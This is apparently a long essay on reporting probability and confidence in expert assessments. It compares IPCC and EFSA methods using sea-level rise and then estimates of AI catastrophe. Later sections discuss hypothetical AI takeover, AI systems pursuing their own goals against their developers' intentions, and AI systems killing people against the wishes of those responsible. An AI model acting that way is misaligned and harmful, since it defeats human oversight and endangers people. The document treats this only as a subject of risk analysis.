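When more information could change the assessment, disagreement made no significant difference, because the officials wanted to wait anyway. When more information could not change it, they were still reluctant to act if the analysts disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser caution that answers to short invented scenarios don't show how large these effects would be in real decisions. But the experiment shows that officials can use information about confidence alongside a probability.

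In their second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online estimated the probability of political events and rated each estimate on all three parts of confidence, using five-point scales. They gave the same rating on all three only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings were at least three points apart. On whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, people generally thought that they had plenty of evidence and wouldn't change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree, a difference that a single confidence rating would have hidden.

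These results are stronger evidence against combining everything into one word than against adding a second message. One expert in the survey by Kause and colleagues objected to combining evidence and agreement, writing, "I do not believe they can be squashed into a single confidence statement." The IPCC's two grades cover the first two of the three parts, if authors report them. EFSA comes closer to covering the third, because it asks assessors to record what further work might reduce each uncertainty they couldn't quantify.

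Duke (2023), *Probability and confidence*, comes closest among these experiments to testing the two formats against each other. Participants read analysts' judgments about three overseas military operations in one of four versions. Two versions gave a probability word and a confidence word, as an IPCC team might, and one of these added a table of percentages. In the other two, the numerical range changed with the analyst's confidence, as EFSA recommends when evidence is weaker. One showed the ranges in a table, and the other printed the range after the probability word.

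Showing the numbers helped people to interpret the probability words in the first two experiments, which had 275 and 796 participants. But no version got people to interpret confidence correctly, whether it used a separate word or a wider range. This was true of both the width of the ranges people gave and their decisions about the operations. Part of the reason may be that people interpret width in different ways. In other research that Hart and colleagues cite, some people regarded a wide range as more probable, since it contains more values, and others regarded it as more uncertain. The proposal by Helgeson and colleagues differs from EFSA's practice in the same way.

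A plain label may make people notice confidence, however they interpret it. In another study in the same review, people chose the option with the least uncertainty more often when the range came with a label such as "high" or "low" than when they saw the range alone. EFSA's reviewers warn that readers given a label may look only at it and ignore the ends of the range.

The most promising result in Duke's study came from a third experiment with 510 people, whose approval of the operations matched the analyst's confidence more closely when the report described the sources of the analyst's uncertainty. EFSA's written account of its sources of uncertainty gives readers this kind of information, and so do the IPCC's grades for evidence and agreement when a report prints them next to the finding.

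## How decisions change when confidence is reported

Suppose a regulator can pay €5 million for a precaution that would prevent a possible harm costing €100 million. On average, the precaution is worth paying for if the chance of harm is above 5%. A panel might report that chance to her as 8%, as 2–20%, or as 8% with low confidence.

If the report says 8%, doing nothing costs €8 million on average, so she pays for the precaution.

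The range of 2–20% extends on both sides of her threshold, so she needs a rule for acting on ranges. The best-known cautious rule, maximin expected utility, judges each option by its worst average result across the range. Doing nothing could cost 20% × €100 million = €20 million on average, and the precaution never costs more than €5 million, so she pays for it. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the two ends of the range, and she still pays if the 20% gets more than one sixth of the weight, since 2% + (1/6 × 18%) = 5%.

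For this decision, "8% with low confidence" is less useful to her than the range, because the rating shows that the figure may be wrong but not in which direction or by how much. She might conclude that the figure is too uncertain to justify spending €5 million, or that the uncertainty is a reason for extra care. If she must decide today and has no other information, she should probably use the 8% and pay.

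Confidence ratings are more useful when a panel gives more than one range, because a decision-maker can then choose how much support a figure needs before acting on it.

### Hill's rule

In 2013 the economist Brian Hill proposed a rule for making that choice, and *Climate Change Assessments* applies it to the IPCC's findings. Under this rule, the higher the stakes, the more confidence a decision-maker needs in a probability statement before relying on it. If a team can raise its confidence by widening a range, as in the nested sets described earlier, the decision-maker uses a wider range when the stakes are higher.

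The argument for the rule compares building a nuclear plant near a town with boarding a bus without a ticket. Both carry a small, imprecisely known chance of a bad outcome. Suppose a nuclear accident is 100,000 times worse than the fine, and the plant's benefits are 100,000 times greater than those of a free ride. Maximizing expected value then leads to the same choice in both cases, and so does maximin, because multiplying every harm and benefit by the same number doesn't change how the options rank. But it seems reasonable to act on a rough guess about ticket inspectors and to want better evidence about the risk of an accident before building a reactor.

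To apply Hill's rule, the regulator first judges how much is at stake. Her own caution then determines the confidence level she needs for those stakes. She takes the panel's range at that level and applies a decision rule such as maximin to it. If the range is a single figure, she uses expected value. Hill's rule needs only a ranking of confidence levels, which is all the IPCC provides.

The table applies it to the 5% example. In the low-stakes version, all the sums are a thousand times smaller, so the precaution costs €5,000, the harm costs €100,000, and the threshold is still 5%. The regulator accepts a low-confidence figure when the stakes are low and requires a high-confidence range when they are high.

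| The panel's report | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (low confidence), 2–20% (high confidence) | Pay | Pay |
| 3% (low confidence), 1–12% (high confidence) | Don't pay | Pay |
| 3% (low confidence), 2–4% (high confidence) | Don't pay | Don't pay |

Confidence affects the decision only in the middle row, where the best estimate is below the threshold but the wider range extends above it. A regulator who had only the 3%, or only the 1–12%, would make the same choice whatever the stakes. With both figures and their confidence ratings, she can base her choice on the stakes.

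The table assumes that the precaution carries no risk of its own. Suppose the regulator could instead replace the chemical in the middle row with a newer one at no cost. The panel's best estimate for the new chemical is 2%, but its high-confidence range is 0–30%. At high stakes, a regulator using maximin compares the old chemical's 12% with the new one's 30% and keeps the old one. So Hill's rule, used with maximin, favours the option with the better worst case, which is often the better-studied one and not always the one people regard as the precaution.

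The rule also needs more information than the IPCC usually publishes. If a report gives only "8%, low confidence", a regulator with a lot at stake learns not to rely on the 8% but has no wider range to use instead.

### Who should be cautious

One objection to Hill's rule is that it builds caution into the way people use science. In the middle row, a regulator whose best estimate is 3% spends €5 million to avoid an average loss of €3 million. If she makes 100 such decisions and the 3% is right on average, she spends €500 million to avoid €300 million of harm. A precise Bayesian would tell her to put a higher cost on large losses if she thinks they are especially bad. If she valued the harm at €200 million, her threshold would fall to 2.5%, and a 3% estimate would justify the precaution. Everyone could then see that she was making a judgment about how bad the harm is.

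The rule's advice can also depend on how officials divide up a decision. Suppose 1,000 factories use the same chemical, which is harmful at all of them or at none. If the regulator decides factory by factory, the stakes are €100,000 each time and she never pays. If she sets one national policy, the stakes are €100 million and she pays everywhere, on the same evidence. Defenders of the rule can reply that the stakes are those of the whole policy, but people may disagree about what that includes.

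*Climate Change Assessments* credits Hill's rule with separating scientists' beliefs from decision-makers' caution. With plain maximin, one range has to express both, so a narrow range could mean that the experts know a lot or that the person using it isn't very cautious. Under Hill's rule, the panel supplies the ranges and their confidence levels, and the people affected by the decision supply the caution. Supplying the caution is hard for climate policy, because the people affected live in different places and at different times.

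EFSA divides the work in the same way, and Benford and colleagues support this with a principle from Codex, the international food standards body. European food law requires authorities to "ensure" protection from harm. This can't mean complete certainty, and EFSA calls the level of certainty that decision-makers accept "practical certainty". Knowing this level in advance would help assessors, but decision-makers often can't give it because it depends on the costs and benefits of each case. One solution is to report intervals at several confidence levels, so that decision-makers can choose later.

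EFSA therefore already permits, for quantities such as intake, what Hill's rule requires for probabilities. If a panel gave two ranges for a probability, as suggested earlier, a regulator could apply the rule to them. EFSA's principles do not allow a panel to widen its range because the decision is important, since the panel would then be making part of the regulator's decision.

### Sea-level rise and the ice sheets

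Coastal planners face a real version of this problem. The West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests mostly on rock below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. If the shelves break up, ice could flow into the sea much faster. Some scientists think the tall cliffs left at the edge could then collapse one after another, a process called marine ice cliff instability. Others doubt it, and there is little evidence to settle the question.

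*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces the several ways the IPCC has dealt with this since 1990. In 1995 the IPCC said that lack of knowledge limited its ability to quantify the risk of a West Antarctic collapse, but it still called the likelihood of a major sea-level rise from one by 2100 "low". In 2007 it said that it could not assess the likelihood of faster ice flow, so it left this out of its totals and gave no likely range for sea-level rise. Some people called this courageous, and others thought it would confuse readers about what the published figures included. The 2013 report gave likely ranges again, with a caveat that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add up to several tenths of a metre.

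In its 2021 Sixth Assessment, the IPCC gave likely ranges for the rise in average sea level since 1995–2014, all with medium confidence.

| Emissions | Rise by 2100 | Rise by 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.37–0.86 m |
| Low | 0.32–0.62 m | 0.46–0.99 m |
| Intermediate | 0.44–0.76 m | 0.66–1.33 m |
| Very high | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |

The IPCC said that, under very high emissions, sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. It had low confidence in these figures.

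The two sets of figures come from the same method with different inputs. For the main ranges, the authors worked out a probability distribution of sea-level rise from each of two groups of ice-sheet projections, with each group drawing on several models. The bottom of the likely range is the lowest 17th percentile in any of the distributions, and the top is the highest 83rd percentile. Each distribution therefore puts at most a 17% chance below the range and at most 17% above it, which leaves at least a 66% chance of a rise within it.

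For the low-confidence range, the IPCC added two more distributions, one from a single Antarctic model that includes ice-cliff instability and one from a study that asked experts for their own probabilities. It could do this only for low and very high emissions, and it did not attach a likelihood term to the result. The top of this wider range, almost 2 m, is again the highest 83rd percentile among the distributions, so at least one of them gives about a 17% chance of an even larger rise if emissions are very high.

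The confidence labels on these figures can mislead a planner applying Hill's rule. The low-confidence range contains the medium-confidence range, so she should be at least as sure that the true rise lies inside the wider one. The IPCC's "low confidence" describes the evidence for the added ice-sheet processes, and the IPCC does not rate how sure it is that the wider range contains the true rise. A planner who had learned to rely only on well-supported figures when the stakes are high might choose the medium-confidence range for a nuclear plant, although Hill's rule calls for the wider one.

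The IPCC has given planners similar advice in plainer words. Its 2019 special report on the oceans said that people planning easily adapted investments often prefer the likely range, while people deciding on critical infrastructure also consider higher figures, including those from lower-confidence methods such as asking experts. The 2021 chapter repeated the point and noted that "likely" leaves up to a 16% chance of a rise above the range. So a port authority that wants to keep the chance of flooding below 5% can't plan only for 1.01 m, the top of the likely range under very high emissions, even if it thinks ice cliffs are stable.

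### How planners used the figures

The earlier caveats did not reach planners well. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on the 2013 report's figures and had no IPCC author among their writers. Four assigned the likely range a 90% probability and one assigned it 66–100%, while the IPCC's sea-level authors had meant about 66%. Four of the five considered an extra contribution from Antarctica, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as a reason. Five is a small sample, but the writers were specialists whose job was to read the report closely.

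Some American states had meanwhile developed their own methods. California's 2018 guidance told planners with low risk aversion to use the 83rd percentile of its projections, and those with extreme risk aversion to use a separate high-end scenario with no probability attached. New Jersey recommended different percentiles for different levels of risk tolerance. An early draft of Maryland's assessment put projections with and without ice-cliff instability in tables, but some of the assessors worried that readers would miss the difference in confidence. The final version kept the projections with ice-cliff instability out of the main table and gave them in the text below it.

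Such guidance seems to affect what planners do. Hirschfeld, Behar and colleagues surveyed 253 coastal planners in 49 countries before the 2021 report appeared (*Global survey shows planners use widely varying sea-level rise projections*, 2023). Of the 143 who used one of four standard formats, 53% planned with a single figure and 13% included a high-end scenario. In Canada, 84% of those using a standard format had a single figure, compared with 24% in the United States. Hirschfeld and colleagues think official guidance probably explains the difference. British Columbia, where most of the Canadian respondents worked, recommends planning for 1 m by 2100, while California highlights its high-end scenario.

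The IPCC's sea-level authors put their low-confidence figures in the main tables and graphs so that they would be harder to miss than the 2013 caveat. This has had some effect. In 2022, a US government task force lowered its highest scenario for 2100 from 2.5 m, set in 2017, to 2 m, based on the IPCC's assessment. The European Environment Agency's *Observed and projected change in global mean sea level* also gives the low-confidence projections alongside the likely ranges. But publishing a figure does not mean that it affects decisions such as how high to build a sea wall. Kopp and colleagues, many of whom worked on the 2021 chapter, say that researchers still have to find out whether the chapter's approach works.

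### Dismissing the figure or treating it as a forecast

A planner who reads "2 m (low confidence)" in a sea-level projection may decide that she can ignore it. The IPCC's summary makes this easy by putting "low confidence" in the middle of the sentence saying that such a rise can't be ruled out. The rating applies only to the projections, not to that statement. Low confidence in a projection of ice-sheet collapse also doesn't imply high confidence that the ice sheet will hold. If scientists barely understand a process, they have equally weak grounds for saying that it will happen and that it won't.

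People who dismiss a low-confidence finding are in effect treating its probability as close to zero, which no one on the panel has supported. In the 5% example, they treat "8%, low confidence" as if it were below 5%.

The opposite mistake is to read the 2 m figure as the IPCC's expectation. It is the top of a range, assumes very high emissions, and includes processes that many ice-sheet models leave out. Kopp and colleagues consider such high emissions improbable because current policies imply much lower ones, and the low-confidence projections suggest that ice-sheet instabilities would add relatively little under low emissions. Even under very high emissions, the median in the IPCC's main projections is 0.77 m. Hirschfeld and colleagues warn that planning with an extreme figure can lead the public and policymakers to expect more expensive and disruptive measures than they may need. For example,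 a town might move a neighbourhood inland because of the 2 m figure when a modest sea wall would have been enough.

Planners can avoid both mistakes by using the high figure to test a plan. An engineer might build a wall for a 1 m rise on foundations that could carry a taller one, and agree in advance on the sea level at which the town will raise the wall. She can use the low-confidence figure to decide how strong the foundations should be, even though nobody has given it a probability. The UK's 2009 climate assessment suggested similar uses for high-end sea-level scenarios, in contingency planning and in deciding what to monitor. Such planning works because the sea rises slowly enough for people to monitor it and respond. It would work less well for a harm that is sudden or irreversible.

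The IPCC's main ranges cover only processes it could project with at least medium confidence, which makes them close to what EFSA calls a conditional conclusion. EFSA's rules would have required the report to describe the missing ice-sheet processes without any word implying how probable they were. The IPCC instead called its high curve a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, a term it defines to cover outcomes whose probability is either low or "not well known". Kopp and colleagues explain that the second meaning is the important one for the ice sheets, but a planner can't see this from the name. EFSA's rule seems better here, because the IPCC's label encourages people to dismiss the high curve.

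But EFSA's rules also tell assessors not to say how large an unquantified effect might be, so planners might never have seen the 2 m figure. EFSA would first have pressed for a probability, however rough. The 2021 chapter says the likelihood of these larger rises could not be robustly quantified, although the experts in one of its sources had given probabilities. An EFSA panel with the same evidence might have written "less than a 20% chance of more than 2 m by 2100, if emissions are very high". A port authority with a 5% threshold could compare the two figures directly and see that the panel had not ruled out a chance above 5%.

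## How judgments about AI catastrophe are stated now

Many people who study AI catastrophe volunteer the kind of rough probability that EFSA asks its experts for. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, who used to work at DeepMind, gave a one in three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years and said that it depends on what people do next.

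Such figures are hard to compare because people attach them to different events and periods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10–20% for the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe. It gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave that figure for the chance that humanity would somehow have ruined its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

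### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys at least ask many people the same question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked 1,321 of them how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

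The question has no deadline, and people could argue indefinitely about whether a given loss of power was "similarly permanent and severe". When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the next 100 years, the median was again 5%. A third group, asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. This event is narrower, so it can't be more probable than the general one. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but medians of 5% and 10% can't both describe one coherent view.

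Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* think the attention such surveys give to speculative scenarios distracts from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the result doesn't depend on one wording, since researchers gave a median of at least 5% for every wording of the question. That is a good answer to the charge that the wording produced the number, but it doesn't show that the number means much, because people who have never thought hard about a question can also give similar answers to several versions of it.

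The choice of respondents affects the answers more than the wording does. Before a public event about the risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from one by AI Impacts was in the 40–60% band. The organisers had added a qualification about "unimpeded" development, and people worried about AI were probably more likely to attend. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

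Language models' answers are much closer together than those in the human surveys. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. An assessor who judged agreement by the number of models giving similar answers would rate it high. But developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes the human surveys, so 241 answers may provide little more evidence than a few would.

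### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The newest estimates from people come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer new questions every few months. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and world affairs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of 19 May to 10 June 2026, when the Institute asked how probable it was that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity (today, more than 800 million people) within some five-year period.

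The experts gave answers for two scenarios. In one, AI progress by 2030 is slow, and AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, progress is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

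These conclusions are conditional, so the overall chance also depends on how probable each world is. Someone who accepts both figures for 2100, thinks the two worlds equally probable and rules out anything between them would get an overall chance of 6%.

A question about the number of deaths is far clearer than one about "disempowerment", but people could still dispute whether AI caused them. Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI causes as large, separate risks. In the rapid world, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI.

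In a separate study in late 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland questioned experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts judged that, if nobody acts to reduce the risks, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026), so a very expensive cyberattack would qualify.

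The Forecasting Research Institute sets the same $100 billion, or 50 deaths, as the threshold for only a "major harm event". The median expert on its panel put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%, so the superforecasters are not complacent about AI in general. The Queensland experts' 10% and the panel's 1% for 2030 can both be reasonable, since one harm involves several hundred times as many deaths as the other, but a newspaper reader who sees both described as chances of "catastrophe" would not know this.

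Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, about half the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. A report that gave only the spread of the experts' best estimates would therefore leave out about half of the total uncertainty.

### What months of argument changed

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the disagreement would shrink if the experts talked to one another. Its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, nuclear weapons and diseases. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, again meaning the death of more than 10% of people, at 20% for the experts and 9% for the superforecasters. For human extinction,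 the medians were 6% and 1%.

The groups were further apart on AI. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. For 2030 the figures were 0.35% and 0.01%. Few participants changed their views, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, although the organisers rewarded people for persuading others. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts also tended to give lower risks. This skill is a sign of general judgment, but it doesn't show whether the lower figures are right.

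In April and May 2023 the Institute tried a smaller and more intensive version. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them look for the questions their disagreement depended on. Afterwards the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found, due by 2030, was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

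The sample was small, with eleven people on each side, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Still, the exercise gives some idea of the difficulty a mixed panel would have in combining its estimates. Averaging the two medians gives about 10%, while taking their geometric mean, another common way of pooling, gives about 1.5%. The choice of rule changes the answer more than sixfold, and neither figure reflects what either group believes.

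Unfamiliarity with AI safety explains some disagreement in the wider field. In another survey of AI experts, the least worried were the least familiar with its basic concepts. But the sceptics in the 2023 exercise had weeks to learn the arguments and still put the risk far below 1%. Some of the gap between them and the worried group was about timing. The sceptics' median probability of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Severe harm included major population declines and very low wellbeing as well as extinction.

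### Words in place of numbers

Prominent researchers also state the risk in words, sometimes just before they give numbers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term when he announced in September 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit arm. On 9 November he opened a lecture in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and anyone who tries to stop them is as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

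He then said it was hard to say what "high" meant, but that the risk was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. A week later, on a podcast, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) shortened this to "about 10%" in its headline, although his words would also fit 6% or 15%.

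Listeners can check the numbers against each other, which they can't do with "meaningful" and "high". A steady risk of about 21% a year gives a 50% risk over three years. That fits Christiano's remark in the podcast that the one-year risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. The 10% figure allows for some chance that they slow down.

Public wording may be milder than private opinion. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" (post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). This is one former employee's account, but it matches the finding that people slant words more easily than numbers when they have something to gain.

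Developers' safety documents also describe risk in words. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act against its developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". A reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million, and EFSA would let decision-makers judge what is negligible.

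The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and other experts prepared for governments in January 2025, described experts' disagreement over loss of control without pooling their views. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This is more honest than reporting an average that nobody holds, but "likely" had no probability range attached, and the summary did not show how many experts held each view or what evidence would change their minds.

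### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. An insurer can justify a probability of a car crash from records of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from what they know about smaller ones. Extinction by AI has no comparable record and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than that.

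Relying on forecasters with good records on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because events will hardly ever show which of them is right about a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% a year and another at 1%, and an official thinks each equally likely to be right. A takeover would be much stronger evidence than a year without one, but it would come too late to help her. After one year without a takeover, she should still give the first forecaster a 48% chance of being right, and after ten such years, 28%.

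*The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody can find an "objective" probability of catastrophe. It argues that subjective estimates still help governments set priorities, because knowledgeable people, including some who built the systems, think the risk is substantial. This supports taking the risk seriously but doesn't help an official decide whether to act on an estimate of 20% or one of 0.12%.

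A decision-maker doesn't always have to choose between the two groups' estimates. A precaution that would remove the risk entirely is worth paying for on either estimate if it costs less than 0.12% of the harm, but only on the worried group's if it costs 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would do good across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They would rule out restrictions on AI development, because only a high estimate would justify them.

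An official who rejects an expensive precaution also relies on a probability, as EFSA argues about food. She is acting as if the risk were below 5%, and the sceptics' number is no easier to justify from records or theory than the worried group's. She also needs a probability to apply a fixed threshold. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are weak evidence, but their argument counts against confident inaction as well as confident restriction.

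### What the record of AI forecasts adds

Forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of catastrophe, can soon be checked. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

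The worst misses were in mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers asked when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median guess was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but few of the experts can have expected one within a year.

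Other forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecasts in one survey about 2025 were close on several tests. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. But on a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low.

Todd's results affect catastrophe estimates mainly by changing how likely each of the two worlds in the panel's question seems. An expert who accepts the panel's figures for 2100, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance has an overall estimate of 3.6%. If the past 18 months persuade her to raise that chance to 60%, her estimate rises to 6.8%. A superforecaster whose low figure for catastrophe depended on slow progress should raise it for the same reason.

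The record of past forecasts is much weaker evidence about the 2% and the 10% themselves. Those depend on whether capable AI systems would turn against people and whether anyone could stop them, and benchmark scores don't test either. Company leaders have the best record on AI progress, and some also give high figures for catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. But predicting how fast AI improves is only part of predicting what it will do. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, so the people who underestimated AI's capabilities did not underestimate everything about it.

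It is unclear how far forecasting skill carries over to questions about AI catastrophe. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers do not yet know how their skill declines on less ordinary ones. These include conditional questions, and the panel's catastrophe estimates are conditional. In their written reasons, the panel's forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity, and no one has a track record on that question.

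## One question about AI catastrophe written in each format

Suppose a government asks a panel of experts whether AI systems will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the panel answers twice, once under the IPCC's rules and once under EFSA's. The grades, probabilities and ranges in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

The panel first needs a well-defined question, and its members agree on this one: "Before the end of 2050, will AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them kill, within a five-year period, at least a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period?" Investigators could in principle settle it by counting deaths and finding out what caused them. The question excludes deaths caused by people using AI as a weapon, which would need a separate question.

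The answer is yes only if three claims are all true. For each claim, the table lists a short name, the grades the panel might choose under the IPCC's rules, and the probability range it might choose under EFSA's.

| Claim | Evidence and agreement | EFSA range |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** by 2050, some AI systems could kill a tenth of humanity if nobody stopped them | Medium evidence, high agreement | 66–90% |
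| **Attempt:** given capability, at least one such system does something that would kill that many people, against the wishes of those responsible for it | Medium evidence, low agreement | 33–66% |
| **Failure:** given an attempt, people don't stop it before a tenth of humanity has died | Limited evidence, low agreement | 10–33% |

### The answer under the IPCC's rules

The panel starts with the question as a whole. Nobody has seen an AI system kill people on a large scale, so the evidence consists of experiments on existing systems and arguments about future ones, and the panel grades it as limited. Members' estimates are far apart, so agreement is low. For this combination Mastrandrea and colleagues allow neither a confidence rating nor a likelihood. The panel may report only the grades:

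> AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them could kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 (limited evidence, low agreement).

The same grades would fit the opposite finding, that AI systems will not do this, so the panel's choice of sentence affects readers more than its grades do. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that they can frame a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missing real dangers, and that each approach emphasises different information. "There is no robust evidence that AI will kill a tenth of humanity" and "AI could kill a tenth of humanity" are both accurate here, but a minister would probably take them as opposite conclusions.

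IPCC authors who can't rate a finding still have to explain what the outcome depends on and describe the evidence on each side. The guidance also encourages them to cover improbable but very severe outcomes, with numbers where possible. The panel could therefore describe other people's estimates in its main text without adopting any of them.

The panel should also rate findings that depend on one another separately, which allows it to say more. Agreement about capability is high, so if the panel has high or very high confidence in that claim, it may give it a likelihood, such as "likely". The rules don't specify what to do about the attempt claim, and the panel might give it low confidence, which the IPCC reserves for matters of major concern. The failure claim gets only its two grades. Readers can see that the experts know most about what AI systems will be able to do and least about whether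 people could stop them, but they can't work out the chance of a catastrophe from one likelihood, one confidence rating and one pair of grades.

### Adding a likelihood with low confidence

A government that receives only two grades may press for something more definite, and the panel might then write "unlikely, low confidence". This breaks the IPCC's rule on how much confidence a likelihood requires. Kandlikar and colleagues reject ever pairing a likelihood with low confidence, and their objection is strongest when the likelihood is extreme.

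On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 0–33%, so a panellist who puts the risk at 0.5% and one who puts it at 20% can both accept the word. The panel could therefore agree on "unlikely" while its members still disagreed widely about the probability.

"Exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) would be more informative, but only some members would hold that view. Adding "low confidence" would leave the minister to guess whether the true figure might be 2% or 30%. The survey of IPCC experts by Kause and colleagues suggests that many readers would respond to the low confidence by raising their estimate of a rare event's probability towards 50%.

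### The answer under EFSA's rules

EFSA has experts make their judgments alone before discussing them. For *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*, a 2021 opinion on treating animal by-products for use in fertiliser, participants had nearly five weeks to give a probability range for each of 52 combinations of treatment and microbe. EFSA encouraged them to explain their reasoning. The AI panel has to give only three ranges, but it has much less evidence to base them on.

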